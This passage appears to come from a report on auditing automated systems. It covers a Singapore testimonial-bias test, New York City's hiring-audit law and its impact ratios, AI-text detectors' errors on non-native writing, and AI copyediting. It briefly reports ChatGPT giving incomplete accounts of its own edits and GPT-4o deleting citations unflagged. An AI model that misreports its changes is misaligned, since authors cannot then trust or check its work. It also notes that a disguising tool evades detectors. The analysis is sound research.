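GovTech concludes that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials", which is stronger than the evidence allows. Neither GovTech nor Resaro describes checking whether the test would have detected a difference large enough to matter, for instance by planting a disparity. The test also used only eight names, one for each combination of gender and ethnic group, so it cannot separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name. The hiring study by Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names.

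### What word lists miss

In a hiring test, a yes or no is the outcome, but a testimonial affects a student only through a reader, such as a member of a scholarship committee, so the auditor has to guess which features of the text will influence that reader. The scoring programs also make mistakes. The formality program was trained on posts from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer website, and may judge school testimonials less accurately. Errors make real differences between groups harder to detect even when they affect all groups equally, and can create false differences when they affect one group more.

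The adjective categories miss much of what earlier researchers found in human-written letters. GovTech cites a 2003 study in which letters for medical faculty portrayed women as teachers and men as researchers, a difference in the nouns. Another study it cites found differences in the length of letters, which shares of adjectives cannot reveal because 2 leadership adjectives out of 10 give the same 20% as 4 out of 20. A simple count also treats "confident" and "not yet confident" alike. Since the categories come from research on gender, there is little reason to expect them to capture stereotypes about Malay or Indian students.

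Members of the team also read a sample of the drafts and found two problems that the nine measures were not designed to catch. The model sometimes invented characteristics for a student, and it did not always understand local awards and programmes. GovTech expected teachers to catch the inventions when editing. Neither GovTech nor Resaro reports whether the model invented more traits, or less flattering ones, for some groups than for others. Human readers could not easily replace word counts, since the two graders of chatbot replies in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only weakly. An auditor could ask readers to rank students from their testimonials alone, which would be closer to the real decision but slower and more expensive.

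The regression also treats any effect of a student's activities as legitimate. If Appraiser wrote less warmly about an activity popular with one ethnic group, the regression would count the difference as an effect of the activity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of bias in hiring, where it persists in anonymised résumés through subtle social and cultural markers.

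GovTech has since run the same testimonial test on dozens of models in its *Responsible AI Bench*, last updated in August 2026. Each model's score depends on its largest statistically significant differences by gender or ethnic group. The scores range from 0.0003 to 0.9223, with an average of 0.275, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. Some of this variation may be noise, because nine measures with four demographic coefficients each give 36 chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and GovTech did not correct for their number, a completely unbiased model would have about an 84% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

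### What the client gave the auditor

Resaro tested Appraiser before its wider release and had no record of real use. It built its own sample of inputs, and the agency advised it on what a representative student looks like. In *Resaro’s Bias Audit*, the company warns that its access to the underlying model or system limits such an audit, and that the results may not represent the whole process in which people use the tool. It doesn't specify what access it had, but the published method needs only inputs and outputs. The audit didn't test the teacher's editing, which could remove bias from a draft or add some. Resaro also advises repeating the audit as the model and the students change.

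GovTech, as the client, chose to have the audit cover gender and race. It then published a detailed account of the method, which is more than many companies do. But the result was favourable, and clients can usually keep unfavourable results of voluntary audits private.

### What New York City requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The employer is responsible for complying, even if another company built the tool and arranged the audit.

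The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same résumé screener can therefore have different obligations.

The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still typically pays for the audit. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

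Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the selection rate in each group, the impact ratios, and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

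The law leaves much of the auditor's work undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the auditor decides how to gain access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can do the required calculations from a spreadsheet of past outcomes without seeing the tool.

### How the impact ratio works

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

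impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

The figure of 0.80 matters because of the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies have used as a rule of thumb to decide when a difference in selection rates deserves investigation. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other threshold, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.50 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

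The ratio does not show how many people it is based on. With 100 applicants of each sex, a ratio of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 1.27. With 10,000 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.76 to 0.84. The rule does not require auditors to publish an interval. In the city's worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more advancing would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unstable figures but also removes the smallest groups from the main results.

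For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25, a difference the required calculation would not show.

The ratio doesn't measure accuracy either. A tool that selects at random will score close to 1.00 if there are enough applicants. The required categories omit age, disability and pregnancy, even though employers discriminate on all three.

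### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to fill the gaps by inferring them from names or other data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study whose authors include Metaxa, worked out how much these gaps could matter. They calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the applicants of unknown identity belonged to it:

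lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

The city's example includes 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The table shows these formulas applied to four groups from the example. Each result is divided by 51.7%, the selection rate for White applicants, which was the highest of any group.

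| Group | Selected | Published ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412 of 797 | 1.00 | comparison group |
| Hispanic | 204 of 408 | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.33 |
| Asian | 302 of 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
| Black | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

These are extreme cases, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group and to have all succeeded or all failed. But Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with known data. Where they could calculate a range, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

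### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything missed in the search. They confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

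These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers posted looked favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

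Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published by employers and vendors up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8. It does show that employers and vendors publish some unfavourable results.

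Some audits in the larger collection also reveal almost nothing about the tool. The city allows invented test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used such data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in other cases the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Auditors who used real records could pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

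### Enforcement up to the end of 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks on employers. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. These instances are only potential because official reviewers face the same uncertainty that Wright and colleagues described. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department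 had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The department gained resources in 2026, but the law apparently stayed the same. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still presented the original law, the 2023 rule and the 2023 guide. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advised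 companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, so the added capacity may not lead to more hiring cases.

### The defence of a narrow measure

Supporters of the law can argue that a narrow measure that many auditors can repeat is better than no measure. The impact ratio requires no judgement about tone or merit and no access to a vendor's code. The required tests are routine enough to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that runs them, though it also lists problems with the reliability of the data. The ratio has also been used outside New York. *Fairly AI x Mind* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes a test of a hiring tool in Singapore that used the ratio to compare invented candidates who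 gave identical answers but differed in sex and race.

When an auditor calculates the ratio from real applications, it can also detect effects that a name test cannot, because it reflects every part of the application and not just the name. But a low ratio may reflect real differences in qualifications, so it is a reason to investigate and not a finding of discrimination. Federal agencies have treated the four-fifths rule the same way.

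Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do some good by making employers record outcomes, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that employers were avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because the people who replace the tools may be more biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit those people.

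This defence is stronger for the formula than for the current law. A repeatable measure allows comparison only if auditors use real data and the same comparison group, and if employers publish bad results as well as good ones. Both research groups recommend a central public collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit before using a tool. Wright and colleagues would also apply the law to any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Without that change, outsiders still could not tell whether an employer that had registered no audit had broken the law.

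## AI-text detectors tested on non-native academic writing

Hiring audits compare groups of applicants instead of counting mistakes, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done the job. An AI-text detector guesses whether a machine wrote a text, so an auditor who knows who wrote each text can count the detector's mistakes. Those mistakes can have consequences when conferences use detectors to screen papers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks in 2026 with a commercial detector called Pangram. The conference rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

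A widely reported 2023 study found that detectors often misclassified non-native speakers' English as AI-generated. The best commercial detectors now almost never flag human writing from before ChatGPT, but few independent tests measure their accuracy on non-native writing specifically. These detectors also often flag text that a person wrote and an AI polished.

### How detectors work

A detector gives a text a score, usually from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, and compares the score with a threshold to produce a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that it can be misleading to read the score as the detector's degree of certainty, as people often do. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can point to the copied source, a detector has no such evidence. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually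 mean?*, reports that writers who say they were falsely accused are left wondering what triggered the result.

The oldest methods use token statistics. They run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each token (a word or part of a word) is. A common summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | the tokens before it))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models usually generate likely words, so detectors that use perplexity treat a low score as a sign of AI. But a person who writes with a limited vocabulary also produces predictable text.

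Zero-shot methods also use a language model's probabilities, without training on labelled examples, but most make a more elaborate comparison. Binoculars, for instance, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the text's wording is more probable than the alternatives a model would generate.

Trained classifiers, such as Pangram, learn from large collections of human and AI texts. It is less clear how GPTZero, another leading commercial detector, works. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as relying on perplexity and on how much predictability varies across the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural network trained on human and AI writing.

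### False positives and base rates

The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags:

false positive rate = human texts flagged ÷ all human texts

An editor usually wants to know how many of the flagged authors are innocent. That depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all submissions that are AI-written. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them AI-written, and its detector catches 80% of those. With a false positive rate of 5%, the detector also flags 45 of the 900 human manuscripts, so 45 of its 125 flags (36%) are wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 93.5%, so accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. With a false positive rate of 25%, 225 of 305 flags (74%) are wrong.

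As AI-written manuscripts become rarer, a larger share of the manuscripts flagged are human-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 manuscripts were AI-written, the detector with the 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50 manuscripts wrongly and 8 correctly.

### The 2023 finding

Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Stanford HAI, the university's human-centred AI institute, reports that 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The researchers attributed the gap to the TOEFL essays' low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict their wording.

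The TOEFL writers were sitting a language exam and the Americans were schoolchildren, so age, task and topic could all have affected the scores, as well as first language. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found an example of such confounding when they repeated the comparison in Czech. One detector they had trained flagged 48% of essays by non-native speakers and 28% of essays by native pupils, which looked like bias. But the pupils' files contained non-breaking spaces, which appeared in none of the other texts. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the pupils' essays, more than in the non-native group.

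Three kinds of detector showed no consistent bias against non-native writers in Czech. Non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than native writers' essays, probably because grammatical errors make words less predictable and Czech grammar offers many chances for error. In English, however, the commercial detector Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the original TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with predictability, so something else must have caused this gap.

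### Manuscripts before and after professional editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared two versions of the same document rather than work by different writers. Its 135,389 pairs came from Wordvice, an editing company, and each consisted of a non-native speaker's original and the version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The design resembles the paired tests in hiring, but the editors changed much more than a name, with additions and deletions typically amounting to 17.5% of the original text. Company rules prohibited AI rewriting and allowed editors to use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation.

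The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. To measure false positives, they used the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and counted every flag as a mistake.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.001 |
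| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.017 |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.012 |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.6% | 99.7% | +0.006 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.038 |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.5% | 26.4% | +0.031 |
| DiVeye | Zero-shot | 2.1% | 0.9% | +0.013 |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.021 |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.003 |
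| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.003 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.018 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.044 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.130 |

The detectors' false positive rates range from practically zero to 100% on the same human-written documents. The same paid edits made MAGE less likely to flag an author and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to do so. These shifts tended to grow with the amount of editing, but that amount explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shift. By the researchers' standard, the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

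The highest false-positive rates are partly due to the study's method. The detectors score text on different scales, so Park and colleagues converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this meant flagging any text with an average log-probability per token above −5 (a perplexity below about 148). Al Ali and colleagues, using a different language model, measured averages of about −2.5 for the TOEFL essays and −3.0 for the American ones. A cut-off of −5 would therefore flag nearly all ordinary English, whoever wrote it. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false positives, but Park and colleagues tested no AI-written texts, so they could not measure how many the detector would then miss.

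The conversion has less effect on the comparison of the two versions, since both went through the same formula. The cut-off can still affect the change in the flagged share, contrary to what Park and colleagues say, because a detector that already flags 100% of the originals cannot flag any more after editing. The paper also gives two sets of rates for the same period without explaining the difference. In the other set, MAGE flags 16.7% of the originals and RADAR flags 88.3%, and editing slightly raises DiVeye's false positives instead of lowering them.

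Each original is compared with its own edited version, so the shifts must come from the wording rather than the author, topic or field. The study cannot show whether detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones, because it includes no manuscripts by native writers. RoBERTa flagged 93% of the originals, but it might flag just as many manuscripts by native speakers. The edited versions cannot stand in for native writing, because the non-native authors still chose the content and most of the wording. MAGE's results come closest to supporting the 2023 finding, because its false positives fell by more than half after a native speaker corrected the English.

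The sample also includes documents other than academic manuscripts. Academic editing accounts for 52.9% of the documents, and a service for admission applications accounts for 37.6%.

### Abstracts polished by AI

Many authors now use a chatbot instead of a human editor. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three detectors on 72 abstracts from journal articles published in 2020 and 2021. Half were by authors at institutions in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, whom Pratama counted as native speakers. The other half were by authors working in countries where English is neither an official language nor widely spoken. Affiliation is only a rough guide to a person's first language, since many researchers work abroad.

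ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each wrote a new abstract from every article's title, and in a separate session improved the clarity of the original. The first test used the 72 originals and 144 AI-written abstracts:

| Detector | Accuracy | Originals wrongly flagged | AI-written abstracts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| ZeroGPT | 64.4% | 16.7% | 45.1% |
| DetectGPT | 54.6% | 31.9% | 52.1% |

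GPTZero's two error rates imply an accuracy of about 98.1%, which is slightly inconsistent with the accuracy the paper reports. The other two detectors were less accurate than a program that called every abstract AI-written, which would have been right 66.7% of the time. Of the original abstracts, 44% were wrongly flagged by at least one detector, with no difference between native and non-native authors.

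GPTZero scored native and non-native authors differently when Pratama tested the polished abstracts. The average AI score was 31% for native authors and 45% for non-native authors. GPTZero rated 11% of the native authors' abstracts as entirely AI-generated, compared with 25% of the non-native authors'. The other two detectors showed no significant difference in average scores. Pratama calls this a trade-off between accuracy and bias, because GPTZero was also the most accurate of the three.

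Three detectors are not enough to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and fairness. An inaccurate tool can look fair because its scores are mostly noise. GPTZero's gap is also statistically weak. Its p-value of 0.036 would not be significant after a simple correction for testing three tools, and the test treated the ChatGPT and Gemini versions of each abstract as independent. The comparison also did not control for how heavily the chatbots rewrote each abstract. If they changed more in the non-native authors' text, GPTZero may have correctly detected more AI wording. The choice of chatbot affected GPTZero's scores more than the author's background did. Scores averaged 56% for abstracts polished by Gemini and 20% for those polished by ChatGPT.

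### Commercial detectors in 2026

In newer tests, the leading commercial detectors produced very few false positives on older human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in the scientific journal *PNAS*. Epoch AI used 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a standard benchmark.

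| Test | Human texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 0 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Originality.ai did worse, flagging 19 of Epoch AI's passages, 16 of them fiction. But a rate like Pangram's on the *PNAS* abstracts would produce less than one wrong accusation among the 900 human manuscripts in the earlier example. None of these tests reports results for non-native writers separately, so the evidence on how Pangram and GPTZero perform on their writing comes mainly from the companies.

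GPTZero says version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study and none of 10,402 American student essays, some by learners of English. Pangram also reports no false positives on the TOEFL essays. A detector that flags none of 91 essays could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%. The TOEFL essays have also been public since 2023, so any company can prepare for a test that uses them.

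Turnitin sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. Its chief product officer told The Markup (2023) that its detector should not have the bias found in the original study, because the company had trained it on writing by multilingual students. Turnitin later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. In Pangram's comparison, Turnitin's false positive rates for longer texts were 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers, while Pangram's own were 0.02% and zero.

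Detectors that avoid false positives can miss many AI-written texts as a result. Pangram labelled between 6.5% and 79.8% of AI-rewritten *PNAS* abstracts as fully human, depending on which of 23 models had rewritten them. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, one for each model. Together, the 23 detectors caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each added its own false alarms. When Karr and colleagues put AI-rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine writing, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had found Pangram robust to a different program of this kind.

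### When polishing counts as AI writing

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite abstracts to "sound better and more human-like". Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites of the older abstracts and 80% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags would be correct if a journal banned all AI rewriting, but if it allowed authors to polish their own work with AI, they would lead to accusations against people who had done nothing wrong.

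In the earlier example, suppose that 200 of the 900 honest authors polish their manuscripts with AI, as the journal permits. At the rates Karr and colleagues measured on recent articles, Pangram would flag 160 of those 200 manuscripts and about 97 of the 100 manuscripts that an AI wrote from scratch. About 62% of the flags would then fall on permitted use. That share is probably too high for light corrections, because Gemini was told to do more than check grammar. Karr and colleagues also used a single cut-off, which ignored Pangram's separate label for AI-assisted text. Still, Pratama notes that non-native authors are much more likely to use AI to improve their English, so they could face more accusations even if a detector treated identical text identically.

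The results for recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues left unaltered are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, with rates by field ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. The researchers found that long and academic words were associated with higher scores, which could put the humanities at a disadvantage. But neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts in theology or political science. Unless the style of those fields has changed, style alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the recent flags, and some of the flagged authors probably did use AI.

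### Obstacles for auditors

Auditors usually cannot establish whether an abstract's author used AI if it was published after 2022, even where journals ask authors to disclose it. Most false positive tests therefore use older writing, which becomes less representative of current academic writing every year.

Companies also do not always explain how their tools turn a score into a verdict. Pratama found that ZeroGPT labelled some original abstracts as AI-written with scores below 30%, whereas the other tools generally used a cut-off of 50%. An outsider who does not know the cut-off cannot tell whether a false positive comes from an inaccurate score or a low cut-off.

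Detectors also change quickly. Epoch AI notes that companies can update them without notice, and it recorded the exact versions it tested in June 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, which the company retired on September 30, 2026, soon after they finished. According to eesel's *Pangram 4 review*, a post on a software company's blog, a new version launched on July 29 with a published false positive rate of 0.0041%, about one in 24,000, and no outsider had yet tested it. An auditor would need about 73,000 texts known to be written by humans to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, even if the new version flagged none of them.

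Some detectors are difficult to test. Pratama left out Turnitin, although universities commonly use it, and recommended that future studies include it. Originality.ai offers no API with its Pro subscription, so Epoch AI uploaded passages through the website. Al Ali and colleagues relied on Plagramme for access to a non-public API, whose limits restricted them to 100 documents per dataset. Pangram let Karr and colleagues use its API, and they still published a critical paper, but a vendor that grants access can also refuse it. Language model providers can also limit tests. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's requirements for using the models' output.

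Park and colleagues had the opposite problem. Anyone can download the detectors they tested, but the manuscripts came from Wordvice, which employs one of the three authors. The company has an interest in the results, since a detector that flags professionally edited work could get its customers into trouble. Some of the results are unfavorable to its service, because editing made some detectors more likely to flag a text. But another team would need Wordvice's cooperation to repeat the study, check whether editors obeyed the ban on AI rewriting, or find out why the paper's two sets of false positive rates disagree.

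## Manuscript copyediting by ChatGPT, Grammarly and a human editor

Detectors sometimes flag a manuscript that its author has polished with AI, whether or not the polishing improved it. Auditors can mark a detector's result right or wrong, but they have to judge the changes an editing tool makes, some of which help, while others make no difference and a few do damage.

In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, August, Gray and colleagues (2026) compared edits by a version of ChatGPT, Grammarly and a professional copyeditor. Their main concern was cost. Copyeditors in the United States charge $55 to $70 an hour, and the one in the study spent about four hours on each paper, so similar work would cost roughly $200 to $280. Many researchers in low-income countries cannot afford that, and many have to publish in a second language.

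### Eight paragraphs and three editors

The team used draft papers by two Ugandan researchers in sexual and reproductive health. They took the second table from each paper and the second paragraph of its introduction, methods, results and discussion, for a total of eight paragraphs.

In place of ChatGPT, the team used U-M GPT, a private University of Michigan service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In October 2024 they gave it one paragraph at a time. They told it to correct errors and improve clarity, flow and style, but to point out any text whose meaning was unclear instead of revising it. They ran the free version of Grammarly, set for an expert audience and a formal tone. The copyeditor worked for a training programme that both Ugandan researchers had attended. She edited the whole papers without knowing that the study would use them.

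U-M GPT returned finished paragraphs without marking its changes, so the team found them with Microsoft Word's comparison feature. The lead author sorted every change into a category. She and three co-authors then reviewed the sorting and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also judged whether each readability edit (a change to style or flow) had improved the text, made no real difference or made it worse.

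| | U-M GPT | Human editor | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability edits | 83 | 21 | 5 |
| – improved the text | 51 (61%) | 19 (90%) | 2 (40%) |
| – neutral | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| – made it worse | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Spelling | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Grammar | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Punctuation, spacing, capitals | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear passages flagged | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| All corrections | 101 | 37 | 10 |

U-M GPT also removed ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. The team had not expected this. They added a category for it during the analysis and left the deletions out of the total.

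### Why the number of corrections is a poor measure

A high number of edits can mean that an editor found many errors or changed sentences that were already fine. The share of edits that improve the text distinguishes these cases, and the human's share was much higher than U-M GPT's. But U-M GPT made more improvements in total, 51 to the human's 19. It would have helped an author most if they could recognise and reject every bad edit. Accepting all its edits would have made 12 passages worse and left the paper with missing citations.

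Authors who need language help may find it hard to tell good edits from bad ones. In *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field*, Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues (2023) had six non-native English scholars edit 17 of their own paragraphs with ChatGPT-3.5. One would have accepted only two of nine suggestions. Another could not tell whether "moreover" and "furthermore" differed. The scholars asked ChatGPT to explain its edits, but it listed only some of them. It made ten changes to one long sentence and reported two, omitting the most useful change, which was to split the sentence in half.

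Auditors need to measure harm separately because some errors are more serious than others. Subtracting the bad readability edits from the good ones would give U-M GPT a score of 39 and the human 18. That calculation ignores the ten deletions, and a missing citation is worse than a clumsy phrase because it leaves a claim without support.

None of these figures measures how many problems an editor missed. August and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lechien and colleagues, in which a professional service found 171 errors in four manuscripts. ChatGPT-4 corrected 86 of them, and 84% of those corrections were appropriate, so it properly fixed about 42% of the errors. The Ugandan drafts had no comparable list of known errors. The nearest equivalent is the seven unclear passages that the human editor flagged. U-M GPT flagged none, despite its instructions, and August and colleagues report that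 it revised unclear text according to its own interpretation. A wrong guess in fluent English is harder for an author to notice than the original unclear passage. Auditors could measure missed problems directly by planting errors in a clean text, much as Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their hiring data.

### What two papers can support

If every edit counts as an independent observation, the 95% interval for the share of edits that were improvements is 51% to 71% for U-M GPT, 71% to 97% for the human editor and 12% to 77% for Grammarly. Grammarly's five edits therefore provide very little information about its quality. The true uncertainty is larger, because the edits come from only eight paragraphs by two authors, and edits to the same paragraph tend to be similar.

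The judges were also the study's authors, and the human editor worked for a programme they knew well. They concede they may have favoured her. They removed the manuscript authors' names before the group discussions, but they do not report hiding which editor made each change. The human editor could also read the whole paper, while the programs received only single paragraphs, although none of her edits referred to another part of the paper.

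The tools have changed since then. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the free version of Grammarly offers less than the paid one, so the percentages are a weak guide to the editing tools of late 2026.

### Measuring a shift in meaning

A panel can judge a hundred edits by hand, but not the output of several models on hundreds of texts. For that, researchers often use text embeddings. An embedding program turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, and it is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

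similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies matching numbers and adds the products. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the two arrows' lengths. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, compared with 1 for identical lists.

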